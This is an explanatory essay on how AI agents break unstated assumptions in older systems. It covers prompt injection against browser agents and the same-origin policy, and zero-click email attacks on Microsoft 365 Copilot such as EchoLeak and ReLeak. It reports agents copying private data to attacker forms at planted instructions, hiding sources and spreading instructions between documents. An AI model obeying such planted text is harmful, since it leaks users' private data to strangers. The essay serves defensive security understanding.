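# When AI Layers Break Assumptions That Older Systems Relied On

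## Implicit invariants and how a new layer can void them

An implicit invariant is a condition that a system needs in order to be safe or usable, and that holds in practice although nothing enforces it and nobody has written it down. The term extends one from computer science, where an invariant is a statement that stays true for as long as a program runs. In a bookkeeping program, for example, debits equal credits after every entry. Programmers often write such statements into the code and have the machine check them. Offices and websites depend on many conditions that nobody wrote down or checks, such as that a human is filling in the form, that a letter from a stranger has no effect until somebody acts on it, and that no employee will read every folder on the shared drive. Putting an AI system between people and the office or website can make one of these conditions false while every existing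 check still passes.

An enforced control is a rule that the system checks on every request, whoever or whatever makes it. For example, if a file's permission list excludes an employee, it also excludes any software running under that employee's account, however fast or capable the software becomes. A folder that is safe only because people find it too dull to open has no such protection.

Implicit invariants also differ from the assumptions behind a formal security proof, which engineers state at the start. Those assumptions form the "trusted computing base", which *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes as the component or assumption that an attacker cannot influence. One of the paper's examples is the no-execute bit, a hardware feature that prevents the processor from running the contents of marked memory regions as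 instructions. Anyone who reads a proof that relies on the bit can see that it holds only if the bit works, and if the bit fails, the engineers know which guarantees are lost. Nobody keeps such a list of implicit invariants, and the people who depend on one may not know that they do.

### Ariane 5

The clearest example is the loss of the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, on 4 June 1996. Less than 40 seconds into its flight sequence, it veered off its path, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a single arithmetic conversion.

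The rocket measured its attitude and movement with two identical inertial reference units, one active and one on standby. Their software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine computed a value called horizontal bias, which depends on horizontal velocity, as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer. The largest value that fits in such an integer is 2^15 − 1 = 32,767, and anything larger makes the conversion fail with an error.

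The engineers knew about this kind of error and had found seven variables at risk of it. To keep the computer's workload under 80%, they protected four and left three unprotected, including horizontal bias. They reasoned that these three either had a physical limit or had a large margin of safety. This reasoning was sound for Ariane 4, because horizontal bias could not reach the limit in the first 40 seconds of its flight path. But Ariane 5 accelerated harder at the start, and its horizontal velocity built up five times faster.

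The value overflowed in the standby unit 36.7 seconds after the ignition sequence began, and the unit shut down, as the specification required after any such error. The active unit ran the same software and failed the same way about 0.05 seconds later. It then transmitted diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket disintegrated at 39 seconds.

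The routine served no purpose by then. It aligned the units before lift-off, and Ariane 4 kept it running into the flight so that a countdown halted in its last seconds could resume quickly, a feature used once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need the routine, but the project kept it for commonality with Ariane 4. By the Board's timings, it would have switched off automatically about ten seconds after it failed.

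*Design by Contract* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997) reports that the 16-bit requirement was written down, but only in an obscure part of one document and nowhere in the code. The Board found that the project's partners had agreed to leave the variable unprotected, but that the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review". In practice, this was nearly the same as not documenting it. The partners also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification, so nobody tested the units against the new flight path on the ground. The Board concluded that such a test would have exposed the fault.

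Jézéquel and Meyer think that a precondition, a line of code stating the largest input a routine accepts, would probably have saved the rocket. Meyer's company promoted a programming language built around such lines, which is a reason to discount the claim a little, and they link to a rebuttal by Ken Garlington. They also concede that the engineers would probably have turned the check off in flight to save computing time. Even if left on, the check might only have raised a different error and still shut the units down. Their argument is stronger for the months before launch, when reviewers could have compared an explicit limit with the new trajectory. The Board recommended identifying every implicit assumption the code makes about the values it receives and checking each one against the limits of the equipment, which requires no special programming language.

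### Therac-25

The flight path of Ariane 4 kept a software weakness harmless, and hardware did the same in the Therac-20, a radiation therapy machine. Its independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks kept the beam off when the settings were unsafe. For its successor, the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, moved much of this work into software and decided not to duplicate all the hardware. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports six massive overdoses, some of them fatal, between June 1985 and January 1987, with eleven machines installed.

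One of the software faults responsible for the Therac-25 overdoses was also present in the Therac-20. At the University of Chicago, it blew fuses and tripped breakers up to three times a week whenever a new class of students started practising on the machine. It was only a nuisance, because the Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off.

The fault also depended on speed, appearing only when an operator went back and corrected an entry within about eight seconds. The operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, had become quick with practice. On 21 March 1986 her screen showed the settings as "verified" and the beam as ready. After the machine stopped, it showed 6 units delivered out of the 202 she had requested. Leveson and Turner report that later simulations put the real dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, when the prescribed dose was 180. The patient died five months later. Safety had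 depended on slow typing as well as on the missing circuits, and nobody had listed either as a safety feature.

### What an AI layer is

An AI layer is a model or agent placed between people and an existing system. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a database, typically by calling tools in a loop until it finishes the task.

Three parties can add such a layer. The system's owner might connect an assistant to the staff's mail, a user might let an agent work in a browser that is already logged in to several sites, and outsiders might send agents to a public form or a help desk. An owner who adds the layer can review the old system first, but may never learn of a layer that a user or an outsider adds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes this point about companies that build customer-facing agents on the assumption that a human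 is at the other end. A company can offer customers' agents a separate interface but cannot make them use it, so an undeclared agent can still use the one meant for humans.

Engineers often add components to old systems, and most of these additions need no special theory. An AI layer differs from them in four ways.

- **It reads free text.** An ordinary program accepts input in a fixed format. An agent takes in web pages, tickets, emails and PDFs, and what it reads can change what it does next.
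- **It acts with someone's authority.** A harmful output from a chatbot is a paragraph on a screen. From an agent, as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out, it may become an email, a transaction or a database update. *Beyond Zero* (2026) adds that agents often receive the full permissions of their human user, which are frequently broader than the user's job requires.
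- **It works fast and in many copies.** *Beyond Zero* describes company infrastructure under strain from authorising tens of millions of concurrent machine-driven actions per second, a pace at which people cannot review requests by hand.
- **It tries other routes.** A conventional app has a fixed program that somebody can analyse in advance, whereas an agent, as Christodorescu and colleagues put it, in effect writes many small programs as it goes. A script that meets a missing menu option stops with an error. An agent may look for another way to the same end, and the missing option may have been the only thing that kept people out.

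Scripts and browser extensions already have some of these properties. A script is fast and can run under its owner's account, but a person wrote its steps beforehand, and a colleague could read them. Human users choose their steps freely but slowly, and they use common sense. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) argues that so much software can rely on undocumented assumptions because people infer missing context and recover from ambiguity. An agent can choose its steps as freely as a person and carry them out as fast as a script, and few older systems had to handle both at once.

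### The confused deputy and prompt injection

Two ideas from computer security explain much of what goes wrong when a program reads strangers' text while holding someone else's authority. The older idea is the confused deputy, a program that is led into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy's short 1988 article, *The Confused Deputy*, introduces it with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

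Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff also wanted the compiler to collect usage statistics, so they gave it permission to write files in its own directory, where the company kept its billing records. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file named it as the debugging output file. The operating system checked the request, found that the compiler had permission to write there, and let it overwrite the billing records.

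Hardy stresses that the code was correct when written. It became wrong when the staff added the licence, which broke the implicit invariant that the compiler had no more power than the customer running it when it wrote debugging output. The compiler then had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that identifies a file and grants access to it. The customer would hand over a token for the output file, and a customer without a token for the billing file could not direct output there.

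Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. An attacker can inject the text directly by typing it to the model, or indirectly, without access to the model, by planting it where the model will later read it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's model that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model complies.

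Web developers met a similar problem decades ago in SQL injection, where text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries fix this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. Language models have no such separation. David C explains that a model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, so developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to use non-AI safeguards to limit what it can do. He also sees appeal in a rule that a model processing a party's text should have no more privileges than that party.

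Training a model to ignore planted instructions helps, but it is not an enforced control. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests still misses 1%, which an attacker can look for. They also see a problem with the goal itself, because agents often need to follow instructions in what they read. An agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool, and one that summarises a software issue may rightly decide to read a second issue that the first depends on. Agents have no safeguard as dependable as the rules browsers use to confine the outside code that web pages load. One such rule, the same-origin policy, stops one website from reading or changing another's content.

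### Silent failure and the four questions

An AI layer silently voids an invariant when the old control still runs and logs success but no longer guarantees what it used to. This happened with Tymshare's operating system, which applied its rule correctly while the company lost its bills. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) describes the modern version. An agent with legitimate access to sensitive files can still fetch more than its task requires or pass the contents to an unsuitable outside tool, and an access log would show only permitted requests.

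An AI layer can also void rules that require two people to approve an action. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that giving an action and its review to two separate agents provides weaker security than giving them to two people. The log would still show two approvals, but the second helps only if the second reviewer is unlikely to make the same mistake as the first. Two copies of one model may well make the same mistake, much as Ariane's standby unit failed for the same reason as the active one.

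Four questions help to take any such case apart:

1. What did people assume?
2. What made it true?
3. What did the AI layer change?
4. Who noticed, and how?

The hardest question is often what made the assumption true, since it may have been only a person's effort, boredom or slowness. It also matters who noticed, because the old control gives no warning when the assumption fails. After the first accident at Tyler, the manufacturer's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the error. After the second, three weeks later, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked through the procedure with the operator and practised until he could type fast enough to reproduce the error at will.

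## Browser agents and the separation of websites

A customer can have their bank's website open in one browser tab and a hostile website open in another without exposing the account to the hostile site. The browser's same-origin policy prevents code on the hostile page from reading the balance, changing the payment form or copying the bank's cookies, the small pieces of data that identify a logged-in user. This protection still applies if the hostile page loads the bank's page inside itself, in an embedded frame like those that show adverts from other companies. Browsers have had the policy since 1995, according to the University of Washington, and it is a large part of why people can open almost any website without much thought.

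An origin is the combination of scheme (http or https), host name and port number in a web address. The browser lets a script on one page read data from another page only if all three match. The http and https versions of a shop's website are separate origins because their schemes differ.

The same-origin policy restricts code but not users, so a user may copy an account number from a bank's page and paste it anywhere. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* that this does not violate the policy, because the user knows about the transfer and has authorised it.

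The separation of websites therefore rests on an unstated assumption that only a person carries information from one site to another, and does so deliberately. There were always exceptions, since two sites can agree to share data and some browser extensions work across sites. *Site Isolation is Dead*, by Lee, Keum and colleagues, describes this as rare before agents arrived. The assumption held well enough because little besides a person could read any page in a browser, make sense of it and type the result into another. Few people would type their bank balance into a box just because the page told them to.

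A browser agent sees pages as the logged-in user sees them, and it clicks and types as the user would. The same-origin policy still blocks scripts from reading data across sites, but it doesn't stop the agent from reading a balance on one site and typing it into another, because no script crosses between origins. The agent, a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, holds the user's authority while reading text from every site it visits.

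### What seven browser agents could read and do

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested the latest stable versions of seven such products in late January and early February 2026. They built small websites on two domains and put a different fact about a fictional Alice on each page. For example, Alice liked cats on the outer page and horses in the frame embedded in it. If an agent mentioned horses when asked about Alice's favourite animals, it had read the frame.

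The researchers recorded a behaviour if they saw it even once, and they repeated each failed attempt at least three times in fresh chats. The results show what the agents did, which may be less than they could do. ChatGPT Atlas has two rows below because the researchers tested it with and without its Agent Mode.

| Browser agent | Reads a frame from another site | Reads a tab from another site | Reads a masked password | Types when the user asks | Types when the page asks |
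|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes, if logged in | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, without it | No | Only through chat memory | No | With permission | With permission |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes, in Auto Browse | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
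| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No | No |

The complete demonstration was on Atlas in Agent Mode. The researchers asked for a summary of a test page that contained a frame from another domain. Text planted on the page led the agent to copy the frame's contents into a form, which sent them to the page's owner. The attack also worked in reverse, with text in the frame extracting content from the surrounding page. The reverse case is more worrying because sensitive sites generally stop other sites from embedding them in a useful state. But a webmail page may well carry an advert, and text in that advert could extract the user's emails.

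Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the same preconditions, since each read frames from other sites and could type into forms. But the prompt injection failed on all three. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's simple test, the user told the agent to do whatever the page instructed, and each agent declined. The researchers did not try anything more elaborate because they were studying the browsers' design, and they warn that a better-written injection might succeed.

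An attacker could also use an agent that can act on pages to forge actions, such as filling in and submitting a form on a site the attacker does not control. Claude for Chrome is the most exposed because it is an extension with permission to run its own code on any page. In one test, it followed instructions in an embedded frame to alter the surrounding page. The user had to confirm first, so the test shows what the extension can do rather than a successful injection. Anthropic blocks the extension from some sensitive sites, including banks.

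The more restrictive products gave attackers fewer capabilities to abuse. Firefox's agent received information about a page only when the user pressed a summary button, which created a visible prompt containing the outer page's text but nothing from or about its frames. Copilot in Edge also appeared to have no information about frames, though it was the only agent that read tabs from other sites without asking. The agents in Firefox, Edge and Brave would not type into a page.

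Roesner and Kohlbrenner distinguish between an agent that cannot do something and one that will not. Firefox's agent never received the frame, so no wording could make it reveal the contents. Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes included framed text in early trials but later stopped, which suggests that the model had access to the text and was declining to use it. Only the first case is an enforced control, though an outsider often cannot tell the two apart.

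For Atlas in Agent Mode and the three products that met its preconditions, the researchers conclude that the same-origin policy is now only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. In an ordinary browser, a hostile page can steal data from another site only by exploiting a flaw in the browser's code, and the vendor can close that route by repairing the flaw. With an agent, the page only has to contain text that the model will follow. Resistance to such text is a rate, as with the 99% monitor that Christodorescu and colleagues describe. If 1,000 users asked their agents to summarise a page with a hostile advert, and the agents refused the advert's instruction 99% of the time, about ten users would still lose data.

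One of the weaknesses they describe does not need an injection. Several agents keep a memory of past chats and mix facts from different sites in it. Near the end of the tests, Comet could list animals that Alice liked, drawing on pages from both domains. A user who once asked about a phishing site that imitated their bank might later ask for the bank's phone number and get the fake site's number, even if the agent had identified the site as fake at the time. The agent has lost track of where the number came from, which a person copying it by hand would usually know.

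The researchers reported their findings to every vendor more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft acknowledged the report and replied thoughtfully. OpenAI declined it because the report did not include a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Perplexity and Firefox had not answered when the paper came out, though the University of Washington's account lists Perplexity as also declining.

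OpenAI's objection has some merit. The demonstration used simplified planted text, so it shows what Atlas does once it follows a page's instructions, but little about how hard it is to make it follow them. The objection is a weaker reason to leave the design alone, because the value of the same-origin policy was that it didn't depend on anyone's good judgement. The paper recommends that users avoid these browsers for now. On their website, Roesner and Kohlbrenner give milder advice, recommending caution in general and particular caution with Claude for Chrome.

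### How often agents carry data across

Wang and colleagues used SOPBench, a benchmark they published in June 2026, to measure how often agents comply with planted requests. In each hostile run, the user first has the agent do a task on a page with private information, such as a bank, pharmacy or email account. The user then moves to a page where strangers can write, such as a Reddit thread or a Google Form, and gives the agent an ordinary task there. The second page contains a planted request for the private information from the first, which is still in the agent's history.

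The researchers paired ten kinds of private page with five kinds of public page, making 50 combinations. They generated nearly all the pages artificially, so no real person's data was at risk. They ran each combination 100 times on three open-source agents, and three times on Comet and Atlas, which they had to operate by hand. A run counted as a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the planted text specified.

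In the published results, Atlas with GPT-5.5 had a total of 99 violations in 150 runs. Comet had 92 in 150 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100 in 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Comet had declined the simple test a few months earlier, so Roesner and Kohlbrenner were right not to read much into that. In their study, Comet also had not read tabs from other sites, but this does not help if the agent remembers what it saw on the previous page.

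These rates apply to users who have already let the agent handle private data and then land on a hostile page, so they do not measure how often ordinary browsing leads to a leak. They also vary widely. With BrowserOS, an open-source browser, running GPT-5.4, hand-written attacks moved data from a human resources site to Reddit in 3% of runs, but attacks that sent data to a Google Form succeeded every time for most sources. The attacker may own the whole form but only a comment on Reddit, which probably explains part of the gap. When the researchers used a second model to refine the planted text over many attempts, the 3% rate rose to 49%, so a low rate against one set of attacks is weak evidence about how the agent will fare against another.

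In one benign test, with no attacker involved, a public page contained a private page in an embedded frame, and the user asked BrowserOS to summarise everything and write the summary in a box on the public page. The agent copied private data into the box in 100% of runs. When the user instead visited the two pages one after the other, the researchers saw no violations. The failure came from a request that a user would think harmless, on a page whose parts belonged to different owners. A person writing that summary might notice that the frame held their own insurance details and leave them out.

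### SOPGuard and its costs

Wang and colleagues also built a defence, SOPGuard, and added it to BrowserOS. SOPGuard attaches an origin label to everything the agent reads. If the agent derives a result from that content, such as an average or a summary, the result gets the labels of all its inputs. Before the agent writes text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If any label differs, it stops the action and asks the user to approve or deny it.

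The inheritance step is hard to get right. For each new text, SOPGuard prompts the model to identify which earlier items it used, because labeling the text with every site the agent had visited would trigger a warning on nearly every action after the second site. With GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3, the labels closely matched those that human annotators assigned, with overlap scores of at least 0.955 out of 1 when up to ten origins were involved. GPT-5.4-mini's labels matched less closely.

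SOPGuard reduced violations to zero in both the hostile and benign settings. It increased running time by 2.07% to 5.79% and required extra model calls, which cost money. Scores on four benchmarks of ordinary tasks showed no statistically detectable drop, though a small drop could go unnoticed with five repetitions.

I would not treat that zero as equivalent to the old policy's guarantee, for two reasons.

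The labels come partly from the model, so attackers can plant text to manipulate the labelling as well as the agent, and such attacks raised the violation rate slightly. The violation rate of zero also depends on users reading the warnings. Approval turns an automated transfer into one the user has authorised, but this restores the invariant only if the user was paying attention. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite years of usability research in which people overlooked warnings or grew tired of them.

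Looking for the planted text itself works worse. Wang and colleagues tested five detectors on hostile and clean pages. One, BrowseSafe, missed 41% to 64% of the hostile pages, depending on the site imitated. Another, WebSentinel, missed at most 1% but wrongly flagged 6% to 44% of the clean pages.

### A stricter rule, tried on a shopping errand

The security firm Trail of Bits proposes a rule that does not consult the model at all. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides the agent's surroundings into four trust zones:

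- the chat context, which holds the conversation and the agent's working state
- third-party servers, chiefly those that run the model
- browsing origins, meaning each website with the user's data on it
- the external network, including sites that attackers control

Data moving between zones without a check creates security risks. Outside text and private data from websites can enter the chat. The agent can then use the chat's contents to change something on a website, or send them out in a request. Any one of these flows may be harmless alone, but if outside text can get in and requests can go out, an attacker can extract the conversation. If the agent can also fetch private pages, the attacker can extract those too.

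Trail of Bits carried out such attacks on several browsers, which it does not name because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure. In one attack, the agent retrieved data from a second website where the user was logged in, because these agents automatically reuse the browser's cookies. In another, the agent silently logged the user in to the attacker's account, where the user might enter private information.

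The proposed rule keeps a list of the origins whose content has entered the chat:

- With no origin on the list, the agent may make requests freely.
- With one origin, it may make requests to that origin only.
- With several, it may make none, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output.

Suppose a user wants a pair of headphones from whichever of two shops sells them for less.

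1. The chat is empty, so the agent may open the first shop. The list now has one origin.
2. The agent can search that shop and put the headphones in the basket, because these requests all go to the listed origin.
3. It cannot open the second shop, which is a different origin.
4. If the user attaches the second shop's page to the chat, the agent can compare the prices. But the list now has two origins, so it can no longer buy from either shop.

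The user has to complete the purchase by hand, or open a separate chat for the second shop and enter the price there. Starting with a web search would not help, because Trail of Bits treats search results as coming from many origins and allows a search only in an empty chat. An agent that searched for shops could not then open any of them. Even a purchase from one shop could fail at checkout if the shop uses a payment company's website.

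The rule does prevent a hostile review at the second shop from making the agent send out the address saved at the first. It fully restores the invariant because a person must again carry information between sites, but that also removes most of the reason for having the agent.

SOPGuard would let the agent visit both shops and interrupt only when the agent typed something from one into the other. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a similar errand, in which an agent checks a discount on a speaker against the regular price in a shopping search engine and has to carry the product's name between two sites. SOPGuard triggered approval prompts in all 25 runs, 33 in total, although the transfer posed no danger.

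### Chrome's origin sets

Google's design for Chrome draws the boundary around the user's task instead of around each site. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a gating function that decides which origins are relevant to the task and sorts them into two sets. The agent may read content from read-only origins, and it may also click and type on read-writable ones. Chrome withholds everything else from the model, including frames from unrelated sites.

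Parker's example is an agent that collects ingredients from one site and fills a shopping cart on another. The recipe site could be read-only and the grocer read-writable, while the user's bank would be in neither set. On the headphone errand, both shops would probably have to be read-writable because the agent does not know in advance where it will buy. Chrome would then allow the whole purchase, though the user would have to confirm before payment. It would not protect the two shops from each other, so text planted at one could still affect what the agent did at the other.

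The protection depends on how well the gating function chooses sites. Parker says that a model checks whether each new site is relevant, and that the function is never exposed to web content, which makes it hard to attack directly. The browser therefore enforces a list that a model helps to write. Roesner and Kohlbrenner find it unclear how the function determines relevance or how well it withstands malicious input.

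Google's first version of the design tracked only the read-writable set, which may explain why Gemini could still read frames from other sites when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it a few weeks later. In August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) again described limiting the agent to origins relevant to its task, but did not mention a separate read-only set.

### Is broad access worth it?

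Vendors want agents to work across sites because many errands involve several sites. When Google launched Chrome's auto browse feature in January 2026, a product director gave the example of Gemini comparing prices on several airline and hotel sites for a family trip, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). Google's *The new era of browsing* also describes shopping from a picture, applying discount codes, and, with the user's permission, signing in through their password manager. Berschadski, who writes for business customers, describes an agent that logs in to several billing sites to collect and reconcile invoices.

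These errands need different amounts of access. Airline and hotel prices are mostly public, so an agent could read them in a separate browser without the user's cookies, which is one of Trail of Bits' short-term recommendations. It would need the user's login only on the site where it made the booking. The invoice errand requires several logins, so it best supports the vendors' case. But it is a weak argument for giving an agent access to every logged-in site by default. That default is convenient mainly because nobody has to decide what each errand needs.

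The evidence since spring 2026 gives little reason to rely instead on the models' resistance to manipulation. On 24 June, Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reported that the security company LayerX had bypassed the guardrails of several AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet. Lee and colleagues found weaknesses that attackers can exploit without persuading the model. In all nine products they tested (two open-source browsers and seven Chrome extensions), an attacker who had taken over the process displaying one web page could then misuse the agent.

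Zverev and colleagues argued in October 2026 that restoring the same-origin policy is the wrong goal. Their speaker errand shows a safe transfer between sites that the policy would interrupt. They also show a harmful transfer within one site, a mock social network where a private message contained an instruction for the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into the user's public profile. The address and the profile belonged to the same origin, so SOPGuard did not intervene, and the address became public in all 25 runs. Trail of Bits' rule would also have allowed the transfer.

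The SPIDES system labels parts of a page instead of whole sites. For example, the operator of an online shop marks the shop's own text as trusted, customers' reviews as untrusted, and saved card details as readable only by the user and the shop. The agent sees placeholders instead of untrusted and private passages. It can ask to see a hidden passage, but after reading untrusted text it needs the user's approval for any consequential action, such as placing an order.

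The researchers tested SPIDES on 28 mock websites under the harsh assumption that an attacker could dictate a model's response whenever the model read the attacker's text. None of the 56 attacks succeeded against SPIDES, while between 53.2% and 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. The comparison somewhat favors SPIDES, because nearly half of the attacks stayed within one site and SOPGuard was not designed to prevent those. It still shows how much harm can occur within a single origin when an agent is reading the page.

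SPIDES completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of ordinary tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it completed about 86%, while an agent with no defence completed 91%. It needed 1.84 approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard, and roughly doubled the cost of running the agent. The tests assumed a user who always recognises an unsafe request.

The larger obstacle is that website operators would have to label their pages and keep the labels correct as the pages change. Zverev and colleagues compare the labels to the accessibility information that many sites already provide for screen readers. The same-origin policy never required such work, because a browser can read a page's origin from its address.

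## Office assistants and text sent by strangers

A browser agent encounters hostile text only when it visits a page that contains it, but anyone who knows an employee's email address can put text in that employee's mailbox. Companies can tolerate this openness because they rely on an implicit invariant that a message can do nothing unless someone opens or acts on it. The mail server stores the text and the mail program displays it, but neither follows instructions in it. If a stranger writes to request the merger documents, the documents stay where they are unless a person decides to send them.

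The invariant had exceptions, such as "zero-click" attacks, in which a message can compromise a mobile phone without the owner touching it. But these attacks exploit faults in the code that handles incoming messages, and the vendor can repair those faults. The wording of a message could not compromise a device unless someone acted on it. Companies therefore concentrated on the moment when an employee acts. They scan attachments and links, label mail from outside, and train staff to distrust urgent requests.

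### How unopened mail reaches an assistant

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office programs, answers questions about a company's material. It searches for relevant documents and gives them to a language model with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the search covers the user's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats.

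Suppose an employee asks why a delivery is late. The search might return a colleague's notes, a confidential contract and an email that a stranger sent yesterday. The system puts all three into one prompt, and the model uses them to write its answer. The employee has not opened the stranger's email and may not know it exists. If the email contains instructions, the model may follow them, because of the weakness to prompt injection that David C describes.

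The stranger cannot log in to Copilot or open the contract, but they can send text to a program that can open it, which makes the assistant a confused deputy.

### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, spent about three months figuring out how Copilot worked. In January 2025 they found that a single email could make it send confidential data to an outsider, and they reported this privately to Microsoft. They named the flaw EchoLeak.

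Microsoft took about five months to repair the flaw, which Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss considered very slow for a flaw of this kind. He said the problem was new and the right teams at Microsoft had to learn about it first, according to Goldman (2025) in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. According to Reddy and Gujral (2025) in *EchoLeak*, it completed the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install.

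Aim and Microsoft made the flaw public on 11 June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both scores rate the attack as easy and requiring nothing from the victim. Microsoft's is higher mainly because it includes harm to systems beyond the flawed component, which is appropriate for an assistant that exposes a mailbox.

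The attack was "zero-click" in the sense that the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything. The victim did have to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email, but that is ordinary use of the product. Ravia knew of no administrator setting or user behaviour that could have prevented the attack.

Nobody has identified a victim. Microsoft told Fortune that the flaw had not affected its customers, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" three days after publication. But a victim would have seen little sign of the attack, because it could also keep Copilot from citing the hostile email as a source. Microsoft's assurance therefore rests largely on what it could see in its own systems.

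EchoLeak got past several protections, each of which depended on an assumption.

| Protection | What it did | What its designers relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Employee login | Kept outsiders from using Copilot | Only people who can open Copilot can give it instructions |
| Ordinary mail screening | Blocked malware and obvious spam | Harmful mail contains something worse than its wording |
| Classifier for planted instructions | Kept suspicious messages away from the model | Hostile instructions look different from office requests |
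| Link filter | Removed links to outside sites from answers | The filter recognises everything that the user's screen will treat as a link |
| List of trusted domains | Stopped the page from loading content from other places | A trusted service will not pass data on to an untrusted one |
| Source references | Showed which documents an answer drew on | The model names everything that influenced it |

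The login is the clearest case of silent failure. It correctly blocked every outsider who tried to use Copilot, and would have kept doing so while an outsider directed Copilot by email. The link filter and the list of trusted domains had ordinary gaps, the kind web developers have fixed for decades. Those gaps became serious once a stranger could influence what appeared on an employee's screen.

### Did the repairs reach the cause?

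Later disclosures suggest that Microsoft mostly closed the particular routes researchers had found, rather than stopping strangers' text from directing the assistant at all.

In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a flaw in Copilot's business search tool. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* explains that one click on a genuine Microsoft link could have exposed emails, calendar entries and files. Security codes for logging in to other services were among the most urgent targets because they often stay valid for several minutes. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, although its numerical score was only 6.5 because the victim had to click. The company fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no evidence of malicious use.

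SearchLeak began with a link instead of an email, so it did not directly test the EchoLeak repair. But the data left in a similar way, through a different Microsoft service on the list of trusted domains. A year after EchoLeak, Microsoft was still assuming that trusted services do not pass data on.

The Next Web goes further and describes three flaws disclosed in six months, each bypassing protections that the previous fix was meant to establish, but its own dates do not support this. EchoLeak became public a year before SearchLeak, and the third flaw, Reprompt, affected the consumer version of Copilot. Varonis reported Reprompt in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026.

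On 3 December 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, published better evidence. Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) describes three new zero-click routes by which an email could make Copilot leak data. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) dates the patches to 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and reports that Cato knew of no real attacks. One route got past a sandbox that, according to its documentation, blocked outgoing traffic. The victim again had only to ask Copilot a question while the email sat unopened in the mailbox. Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made".

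Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure*, that hidden text in a Word document could make Microsoft Copilot alter a report and copy the same instructions into the finished file, which then affected the next document. Two fixes had not removed the underlying flaw.

Other disclosures fit the pattern, though the public details are thinner:

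- In October 2025, Spain's cybersecurity institute listed two more Copilot flaws scored at 9.3, in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59286* (2025). Both could let an outsider obtain information over a network.
- The same month, Red Hot Cyber's *A serious bug in Microsoft 365 Copilot leads to data exfiltration* (2025) covered the researcher Adam Logue's finding that planted instructions could extract recent emails.
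- In August 2026, Lahav (2026), in *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, showed that a malicious document could give an outsider continuing control of a Copilot session.
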